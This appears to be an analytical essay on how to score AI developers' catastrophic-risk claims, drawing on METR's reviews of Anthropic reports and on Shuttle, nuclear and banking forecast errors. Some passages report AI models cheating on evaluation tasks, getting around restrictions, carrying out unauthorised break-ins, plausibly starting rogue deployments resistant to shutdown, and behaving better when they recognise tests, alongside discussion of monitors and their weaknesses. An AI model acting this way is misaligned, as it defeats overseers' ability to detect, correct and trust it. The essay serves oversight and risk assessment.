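METR was less comfortable with the reasoning this time and marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Some minor misbehaviour had already escaped those tests. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its time-horizon tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had tested the two models somewhat differently. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had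 probably overstated the model's skill. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees and made few falsifiable predictions. METR (2026) also acknowledges it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been on sale for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of public use are reasonable evidence about a model's abilities, because users would probably have shown off anything dramatic, but much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

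### The survey behind the February 2026 report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the risk from automated research, in which AI takes over scientific work and makes harmful technology advance too fast. Anthropic again called the risk from Opus 4.6 very low, relying mainly on the same 16-person survey because its models now passed most of its automated tests of autonomy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the evidence was "inadequate to establish this".

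The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have answered "unlikely" while putting the chance at 40%, which is not very low. The survey also asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff toward reassuring answers.

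Three of the 16 employees said the replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five but had only summaries of the conversations.

METR also thought that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because progress might accelerate enormously if AI carried out all the experiments, even if people chose the direction of research. In November, METR found rapid acceleration at a company that still needed its researchers, which suggests that the worry was justified.

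METR nevertheless accepted the February conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate a field of research. In Ord and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's argument was flawed, but a better argument supported the same conclusion.

METR wrote two versions of this review. It based the original on the report as Anthropic had published it, and the update on corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Both reach the same verdict, but the original also treats the miscounted survey answer as a significant issue and notes that Anthropic had left out the word "modest", which made the survey result sound stronger. METR (2026) recommends reading the original. It is also the better version for scoring Anthropic, since the update gives credit for corrections that Anthropic hadn't yet made.

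| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict on it | Significant objections in the final version | Significant objections dropped along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk of sabotage | Accepted | 3 | At least 3 |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Very low risk of sabotage | Accepted | 6 | 2 |
| May 2026, Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low risk from automated research | Accepted on other evidence | 4 | 1 |

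The failure rate from these reviews depends on what counts as a failure. If only a rejected conclusion counts, Anthropic failed none of the three, and the neutral prior gives an estimate of 20%. If an inadequate argument counts, it failed one, and the estimate is 40%. If any significant objection counts, it failed all three, and the estimate is 80%. The 40% estimate is the one to use in Ord and colleagues' formula. But the three reviews involve one developer and one reviewer, and two of them concern the same model, so they amount to fewer than three independent cases.

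A review that Anthropic disliked might also have gone unpublished. In March and May, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It used this power only to have METR reword one minor point, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed a veto. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block their publication.

### Four companies at once

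METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives METR's own assessment of the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than starting from a developer's claim. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored such models. METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

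A small rogue deployment can be plausible even if the risk is "very low". In March METR had agreed with Anthropic that the danger of a lasting rogue deployment added little to the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6. A small group of agents that staff could find and stop would do limited harm. But a reader who saw only "very low" might not guess that METR thought a small rogue deployment was plausible.

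METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits METR's warning but can't confirm it. OpenAI had launched those agents for an authorised test, so whether they count as a rogue deployment is a judgement call. METR had also said only "plausibly", so it wouldn't have been wrong if nothing had happened.

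The companies couldn't veto this publication, which METR calls a meaningful improvement. But each could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information, and each could redact whatever it wanted. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Its joint verdict therefore can't be counted as part of any one company's track record.

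### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has since raised its own verdicts. A higher verdict may mean that the new model is more dangerous or that the old verdict was wrong, and only the second counts as an error.

| Date of verdict | Subject | Verdict | Stated reason for the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Sabotage by Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A more capable model that works with more autonomy | The model |
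| August 2026 | Sabotage by Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model | Low | Recent hacking incidents and greater uncertainty | Mostly Anthropic's confidence |
| August 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons, as of February | Low instead of very low | Filters with a gap that Anthropic had missed | The judgement |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains the April change. Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-behaved model the company had released, but it was also much better at getting around restrictions, and staff gave it more independent work. Anthropic concluded that its protections would have to improve faster to keep risks low, and at first said it had an achievable path to doing so. Three days later it narrowed that assurance to the kinds of misbehaviour it had already identified in Mythos Preview, so anyone scoring the original claim would need the first edition.

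The August change in the sabotage verdict is harder to classify because Anthropic didn't say its earlier verdict had been wrong. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose "low" because of the incidents. In September, Anthropic used "low" again for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic did correct a judgement on chemical and biological weapons. According to rud.is, it discovered that its classifiers had had a gap for 11 months and retroactively changed its February verdict. This is the nearest thing to a failed claim about catastrophic risk. No catastrophe followed, but the verdict had relied partly on a protection that wasn't fully there. METR's review couldn't have caught the mistake because it didn't cover those sections. The February report covered four threats, so one verdict in four has turned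 out to rest on a false premise, which gives an estimated failure rate of 33% with the neutral prior.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models don't meet the new threshold, but by its own account of how much they may help attackers, they might well have met the old one.

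### Who reviewed the August report

The August report came out without an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request one but hadn't, according to thezvi and The Next Web. The report did include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. In November, METR published a review of the section on automated research. It didn't cover the sections on sabotage or on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had raised its verdicts.

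Outside reviewers have influenced Anthropic's practice in other ways. In March, METR recommended monitoring close to 100% of the work that models do in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from 10%. By August, thezvi reports, one automated monitor was reading all the written reasoning from the agent programs that most employees used most often, and another was checking a quarter of those programs' potentially consequential actions. A METR employee had also attacked the monitors and found new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

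### Why a second opinion isn't an outcome

A reviewer who agrees with a developer supplies a second estimate, which is no substitute for a road's final accounts, because both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. If the developer and the reviewer each misjudge a risk with probability *e*, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = *e*² + ρ × *e* × (1 − *e*)

If a developer and its outside reviewer are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. That rises to 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the reviewer adds nothing.

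METR and Anthropic could make the same mistakes for several reasons. METR got much of its evidence from Anthropic and couldn't always check it. In 2025, for example, it couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Both also relied on tests that a model might recognise as tests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the most important claim in Anthropic's August argument is that its models are unlikely to be able to act covertly. Many of the other claims take the absence of detected misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. If a model could hide misbehaviour from Anthropic's monitors, a reviewer who read the monitoring results would probably miss it too.

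A reviewer's agreement with a developer is stronger evidence when the reviewer has gathered its own data. For its May verdict, for example, METR relied on its own measurements after rejecting Anthropic's survey. Disagreement is informative even when the reviewer has only the developer's documents. No experiments were needed to notice that the lowest answer on a survey was "below 50%", or that one employee hadn't answered. A regulator could therefore use reviews to estimate how often developers' arguments contain flaws, but not how often their conclusions are true.

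### What a scorable claim would contain

"Very low" can't be scored because Anthropic hasn't defined it. thezvi complains that nothing precisely separates "very low", "low" and "medium". For the August risk, Anthropic thought the evidence probably supported "very low" but published "low", and thezvi would have said "medium" on the same evidence. A year without a catastrophe would fit all three verdicts equally well, and if one happened, Anthropic could say that unlikely things sometimes happen.

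Splitting the risk into parts doesn't solve this if the parts are also in words. In the August report, as the LessWrong post explains, Anthropic treats each kind of misalignment as a product:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that protections don't prevent

For misalignment that Anthropic has already observed, the three factors are "high", "low" and "low". If "high" means near certainty and harm is measured as a fraction of a catastrophe, the product is 1 in 100 when "low" means 1 in 10, and 1 in 10,000 when "low" means 1 in 100. Anthropic's April update contains one number, defining a "very large increase" in danger as, for example, a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. But nobody can check a 50% rise without knowing the likelihood it started from.

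To be scored, a risk claim needs to give the probability of an event within a set period, and someone has to judge whether the event happened. Forecasters have made claims that meet most of these requirements. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group estimated 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%, a difference that verbal ratings could have hidden. Nobody can score those estimates for decades, so the participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds most. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study.

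Developers could do the same with the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic might claim, "There is a 5% chance that one of our models will gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers between January and June 2027, and METR will decide from our logs whether it happened." If developers made 20 independent claims at 5%, we would expect about one event. Four events would suggest that their probabilities were about four times too low, since four or more would happen only 1.6% of the time if the 5% figures were accurate. A regulator could then raise the next 5% claim to about 20%, much like Flyvbjerg's uplift. This would correct forecasts of break-ins but not forecasts of catastrophe.

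Anthropic's August argument contains claims that could take this form. The company reasons that a model attempting serious harm would probably try several times, that monitors would catch at least one attempt, and that staff would then limit the damage. thezvi objects that Anthropic found the three break-ins its models had carried out only through a retrospective review. Anthropic gave no detection rate that those break-ins could contradict, but it has tested its monitors. One monitoring stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, and in two tests it also discarded most of the real misbehaviour. Anthropic could predict what share of planted misbehaviour its monitors will catch within a week, and outsiders could plant it and count how much is caught.

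METR has asked for something like this since its first review. In 2025 it recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, and in 2026 it repeated that too few of the company's claims could be proved wrong. Anthropic's August report partly addresses this with a test of whether models can diagnose problems that the company's researchers have already solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, and its best model scored 62.8%. Readers can compare later models' scores with that estimate. It would be wrong if a model scored 85% and still couldn't replace the staff, or replaced them at 70%, but someone outside Anthropic will have to judge whether either has happened.

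## Industries where the predicted failures have since occurred

NASA managers, nuclear regulators and banks all put numbers on rare failures before the failures happened. Anyone can therefore calculate how wrong they were, much as Flyvbjerg did for road budgets:

error factor = observed failure rate ÷ stated failure rate

A factor of 1 means the claim was accurate, and a factor of 10 means failures were ten times as common as claimed.

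### Two Shuttles in 135 flights

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986 and Columbia during its return in 2003, a rate of about one loss in 68 flights. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The actual loss rate was about 1.5 times the engineers' estimate and about 1,500 times the managers'.

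Two losses are too few for a precise rate. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, so the engineers may have been right, while the managers were wrong by a factor of at least 180. Accounts of the managers' claim also differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's director of shuttle operations gives the agency's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, which would make the observed rate about 150 times the estimate.

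NASA later recalculated the risk of each stage of the programme, using what it had learned from all the flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents exposed its main causes. She estimated the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. A newspaper account on the space history site collectSPACE gives slightly higher risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. If the risk was 1 in 12, even the engineers had underestimated it by a factor of eight.

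The recalculated figures come from a model and could be too high. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance that all of the first 24 flights would return safely was only 12%, and at the newspaper's figures it was 7%. But those 24 safe flights were also poor evidence for the managers, because by the 3/*n* rule they showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 8.

NASA already had a launch record that could have corrected its managers' risk estimates. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, even that lower rate meant a risk of nearly 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials set the record aside, arguing that those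 rockets carried no crew and that the chance of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

An AI developer could likewise dismiss its record of broken filters by arguing that it takes more care when lives are at stake. NASA did take more care, and boosters destroyed one Shuttle in 135 flights. That failure rate is lower than the 1 in 50 the reference class suggested, but hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000.

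Managers also treated warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had partly eroded the boosters' rubber seals. One seal had lost a third of the depth that a test seal could lose before failing, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so any erosion showed that nobody understood them. In the main engines, NASA first counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but later counted only a broken one. Anyone scoring AI claims should check for similar changes, such as Anthropic's new threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

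Engineers sometimes disagreed with one another. Feynman recorded four estimates of the chance of a main engine failure. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000 and managers at 1 in 100,000. No Shuttle was ever lost to an engine failure, but 135 flights can rule out only risks above about 1 in 45, so the record is consistent with all four estimates. Feynman suggested that the managers either wanted to secure funding or sincerely believed their figure because they weren't talking to their engineers. Flyvbjerg explained low road budgets in much the same two ways.

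### A margin for risks that analysts miss

A method close to Flyvbjerg's uplift already exists for accident risks. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the full risk early in a programme with the risk analysts could have calculated from the causes they understood at the time. The full risk was about five times the calculable risk just before the Challenger flight, and about ten times for the Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, built in a hurry during the Cold War. They turned these ratios into margins for new systems, expressed as multiples of the calculated risk.

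| New system | Margin to add | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | About 1 times | Delta rocket |
| Moderate time pressure, or new technology with safety first | About 2 times | Atlas rocket, adjusted Shuttle figures |
| Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule as important as safety | About 4 times | Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology far beyond experience | Up to 9 times | Soyuz family |

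With a margin of 4, a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes 5 in 100,000, and with a margin of 9 it becomes 1 in 10,000. A leading AI company would probably claim to belong in the second row of the table, and its critics would put it in the last. The choice has a limited effect, because the corrected risks for those two rows differ by only a factor of about three.

The evidence for each row is thin because it mostly comes from a single rocket family. Delta's data imply a margin of about zero, and Benjamin and colleagues recommend a margin of 1. The margins also apply to detailed calculations that add up the known ways a system can fail. AI developers have published no such calculation for catastrophe, and the Shuttle managers' figure didn't come from one either. A margin of 4 would have raised the managers' estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000, which was still hundreds of times too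 low.

Detailed calculations can also leave out whole kinds of failure. Williams, Ross and Nieberding report in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that Shuttle risk assessments made after Challenger were still many times too favourable, largely because analysts counted faulty parts but not human mistakes. In 1999 a Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit because someone had typed a zero instead of a one in its flight software. Several checks missed the mistake, and launch staff who noticed something odd didn't follow it up. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff similarly received an alert about their agents and let the test continue.

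### Which meltdowns to count

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in the 14,766 years that the world's power reactors had run by the end of 2011. That is about one in 3,700, or 5.4 times the estimated rate. With so few events, their 95% interval runs from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442, so this error factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. Other counts of core melts give different factors.

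| Source | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 5.4 |
| A letter in the magazine Inference | 5 | 16,097 | 1 in 3,219 | 6.2 |
| The book chapter *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |

Three reactors melted at Fukushima in 2011. Rose and Sweeting count them as one event because one earthquake and tsunami caused all three, just as correlated observations reduce an effective sample size. The letter in Inference counts each reactor. Rose and Sweeting leave out melts in military and experimental reactors but include a British power reactor that partly melted in 1967, which Benjamin and colleagues omit. The count of 11 includes smaller melts, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France.

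The 1975 study analysed American reactors. By the end of 2011 the United States had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in 3,731 reactor-years. If the study was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so the American record doesn't refute it. The worldwide record nearly does, because the same rate would produce four or more melts in 14,766 reactor-years less than 1% of the time. But that record includes Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a design the study didn't examine. Defenders of the study can therefore set aside most of the evidence against it by counting a narrower set of reactors.

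The study may have been fairly accurate for the causes that analysts had considered. Benjamin and colleagues argue that only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk, which gives a rate of one such meltdown in about 15,000 reactor-years. The control room at Three Mile Island lacked instruments to show operators what was happening, and operators at Chernobyl made mistakes that the risk analyses of the time didn't cover. Most of the error therefore came from what the argument left out, which Ord and colleagues' formula accounts for.

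Risk estimates seem to be further off for the worst accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds three to five core-damage events where the usual assumptions predict about one, but concludes that analysts had underestimated the frequency of accidents costing more than a billion dollars by about a hundredfold. If this pattern holds for AI, a correction based on a developer's errors about minor incidents would leave its estimates of catastrophic risk too low.

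### Replies from the industry

Some nuclear engineers objected to correcting risk estimates by counting accidents. Lellouche (1981), of the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, wrote two years after Three Mile Island that he considered the 1975 estimate of core melts "quite conservative". Chernobyl followed five years later. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method"*, made a better argument, that it would be wrong to treat Three Mile Island as just another data point. They expected evidence about such rare events to come mostly from expert opinion, and experts do learn more from an accident than a count can record.

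Operators also change their plants after an accident, so old accidents may be a poor guide to the risk from today's reactors. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), accidents costing over $20 million became much less frequent after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting used two lists of accidents to test whether the industry had learned from experience. On the longer list, of 99 accidents, the rate fell from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 0.4 in 2010. On the shorter list, of 16 more serious events, the rate stayed around 1 per 1,000 reactor-years after the first few years, with no clear improvement.

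*How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) rejects the assumption behind simple counting that accidents are independent. Its method gives recent events more weight, and it raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold after Fukushima. A simple average rises by about a third when a fourth melt is added to three. A regulator correcting AI developers' risk claims would face the same choice between methods after a major incident, and should settle on one before an incident happens.

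Nuclear accident records are also incomplete. Countries must report significant events to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the reports stay public for only 12 months, so Rose and Sweeting used lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic. The academic's list has 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 if the rate there had matched other countries'. Rose and Sweeting couldn't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or whether accidents there were more likely to become public. AI developers that search their own logs and publish what they find similarly risk looking worse than those that don't, because more of their incidents become known.

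### A multiplier that depends on a bank's own forecasts

Bank supervisors have used a firm's own record to correct its risk figures since the late 1990s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published the rule in 1996. Each day, a bank that uses its own risk model calculates its value at risk, a loss it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. It then compares this forecast with the day's actual result, and a loss larger than the forecast counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate bank should have two or three exceptions. Supervisors multiply the bank's risk figure to set the capital it must hold against trading losses, and the multiplier rises with the number of exceptions.

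| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rule | Multiplier, current Basel standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Committee's current standard dates from 2019 and nominally took effect in January 2023, but it binds banks only where national regulators adopt it. Canada and Japan had adopted it by the end of 2025, while supervisors in the United States, Britain and the European Union still used the 1996 scale. The new multipliers are lower because they apply to a harsher measure, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases during a period of market stress, but supervisors still count exceptions against the 1-in-100 forecast.

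The zones allow for luck. A bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, so the penalty starts small and supervisors may consider the reasons. The chance of ten or more is only about 0.03%, so supervisors presume that a model in the red zone is wrong. But the test can miss inaccurate models. A bank whose losses exceed its forecast twice as often as it claims still lands in the green zone 44% of the time.

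This works because a bank makes a numerical claim every day and learns the outcome in the same unit a day later. The stated probability is also fairly high. If a bank instead forecast the loss it expected to exceed on 1 day in 100,000, it could understate the risk a hundredfold and still have a 78% chance of no exceptions in a year.

Banks responded to the rule by overstating their risks. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, studied 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks and found two exceptions, where accurate forecasts would have produced about 74. The rule penalises only forecasts that are too low, so a cautious bank may prefer holding a little more capital to explaining exceptions to its supervisor. An AI developer under a similar rule might also overstate its risks, which would be safer than understating them but less informative.

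The rule failed to prepare banks for the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Many models relied on a few years of calm prices, when top-rated mortgage securities had barely moved, so they calculated a tiny risk of holding them. When the securities' prices collapsed, the Swiss bank UBS recorded dozens of exceptions over the two years. By then it had lost the money that the extra capital was supposed to cover. Even a bank in the red zone had to raise its capital for these risks by only a third, because its multiplier rose from 3 to 4. An exception also counted the same whether the loss was 1% above the forecast or ten times the forecast. In 2009 the Committee added a charge based on losses in a stressful period, because recent prices had been a poor basis for predicting losses.

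AI developers could copy the part of the banks' approach that works. A company might forecast how often its monitors will block an agent from reaching a forbidden system, compare the forecast with the actual count each day, and widen its safety margins when the counts are higher than forecast. A regulator could check the forecasts' accuracy within months. But as with the banks, this method would correct errors about frequent, small events and could miss a disaster of a kind that had never happened.

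### Error margins on the speed of light

Scientists understate uncertainty even when they have nothing to sell. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old published values with better measurements made later, and found that the true value fell outside the stated margin far too often. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The actual value is 299,792, so he was off by four times his margin. Several teams had obtained similarly low values around then. Henrion and Fischhoff suggested that physicists may look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with accepted values than when it agrees.

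Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed using such a history to widen new margins. The analyst first measures each past surprise in units of the uncertainty stated at the time:

surprise = difference between the old value and the later one ÷ old standard error

If stated errors were accurate and followed the usual bell curve, only 5% of surprises would be larger than 1.96. Shlyakhter found that large surprises were much more common and that a simple curve described them:

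chance of a surprise larger than *x* ≈ *e*^(−*x*/*u*)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and the analyst fits *u* to the past record. The value of *u* was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for forecasts of population and energy use. Setting the chance to 5% gives *x* = 3*u*, so a 95% range should extend 3 standard errors each way for a physical measurement and 9 for an energy forecast, instead of the usual 1.96. An energy forecast of 100 with a standard error of 5 would have a stated range of about 90 to 110, which the correction widens to 55 to 145.

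The method suits METR's time horizons, which come with error ranges and which METR sometimes measures again, but not a developer's "very low".

### Comparing the factors

In the last two rows, the stated failure rate is 5%, the share of true values that should fall outside a 95% range, and the observed rate comes from Shlyakhter's curve.

| Claim | Stated rate | Observed rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
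| Shuttle managers, loss per flight | 1 in 100,000 (or 1 in 10,000) | 1 in 68 | 1,500 (or 150) |
| Shuttle engineers, loss per flight | 1 in 100 | 1 in 68 | 1.5 |
| Reactor Safety Study, core melts per reactor-year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,300 | 4 to 15 |
| Canadian banks, exceptions per trading day | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,677 | 0.03 |
| Physical measurements | 5% | 14% | 3 |
| Population and energy forecasts | 5% | 52% | 10 |

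The smallest risk claims tend to be too low by the largest factors. This is partly arithmetic, since a claim of 1 in 100 can be too low by a factor of at most 100, while a claim of 1 in 100,000 can be too low by a factor of up to 100,000. It also fits Ord and colleagues' reasoning that the smaller the claimed risk, the more of the real risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument.

The method behind an estimate also matters. The Reactor Safety Study worked through possible accidents in detail and was wrong by a factor of 4 to 15, while the Shuttle managers cited their confidence in crewed spaceflight and were wrong by a factor of 150 or more. Anthropic's risk reports fall somewhere between the two because they give a detailed argument but no probability. No single factor from the table would be a fair correction for them, and anyone who uses one should show the results for factors of both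 5 and 1,000.

### Attackers, new models and short histories

An error factor borrowed from engineering is probably too small for claims about misuse. A pump's failure rate last year is a fair guide to this year's, but a safeguard's failure rate may rise after release even if nobody changes the safeguard. This is because people look for ways to jailbreak models and share their methods, as UK AISI's automated attack on the best-defended systems illustrates. Claims about a model's own actions have a similar problem, since a model, unlike a reactor, may behave better when it recognises a test.

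AI models also change much faster than rockets. Benjamin and colleagues would drop their margin only after at least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and only if there were signs that the risk had levelled off. In their data, the chance of losing a rocket roughly halved after the first 40 flights, because engineers fixed each hidden fault once it caused a failure. Developers replace a leading model within months. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5.

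The argument that each AI model builds on the last is weaker than the same argument for the American Delta rocket. Delta's designers started from the Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so Delta began with few hidden faults. A new AI model usually has abilities that its predecessor lacked, and nobody has had time to find the failures that those abilities make possible. Even small changes can raise a risk. When NASA followed workplace safety rules and stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more debris hit the vehicle and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

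AI's short history is harder to compensate for. It took 24 safe flights and a disaster to refute the Shuttle managers' risk estimate. It took more than three decades of reactor operation after 1975 to produce an estimate of the core melt rate, which analysts still dispute. In both cases, most of the evidence for correcting the earlier estimates came from accidents that a timely correction might have prevented.

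### Industries remembered for their disasters

People study Challenger and Chernobyl because they happened, which biases any correction factor drawn from them. If 1,000 technologies each carried a 1% lifetime chance of disaster, and their makers all stated it correctly, about ten would have a disaster. A historian who studied only those ten would see a claimed risk of 1% and a failure rate of 100%, and would conclude that the makers had understated the risk by a factor of 100, even though every claim was accurate.

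Overestimates of risk also occur but attract less attention. During the Apollo programme, NASA commissioned General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that the result was below 5%. Six of the seven missions that set out to land succeeded. The calculation strengthened NASA's dislike of numerical risk estimates, so it may have contributed to the much worse underestimate that followed.

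Selecting cases because they failed can't explain all of the overconfidence. Henrion and Fischhoff studied estimates of physical constants, which weren't chosen because of any disaster, and still found margins that were too narrow. The solid-rocket record that NASA set aside included every flight, successful or not. So does the count of the world's launches between 1957 and 1999, which Benjamin and colleagues put at 390 failures in 4,378 attempts. An error factor borrowed for AI should come from a class defined without regard to outcomes, such as every reactor licensed under one rule or every rocket launched in one period. The nuclear factor of 4 to 15 is better evidence than the Shuttle managers' 1,500 because it comes from all power reactors, including the great majority that never melted down.
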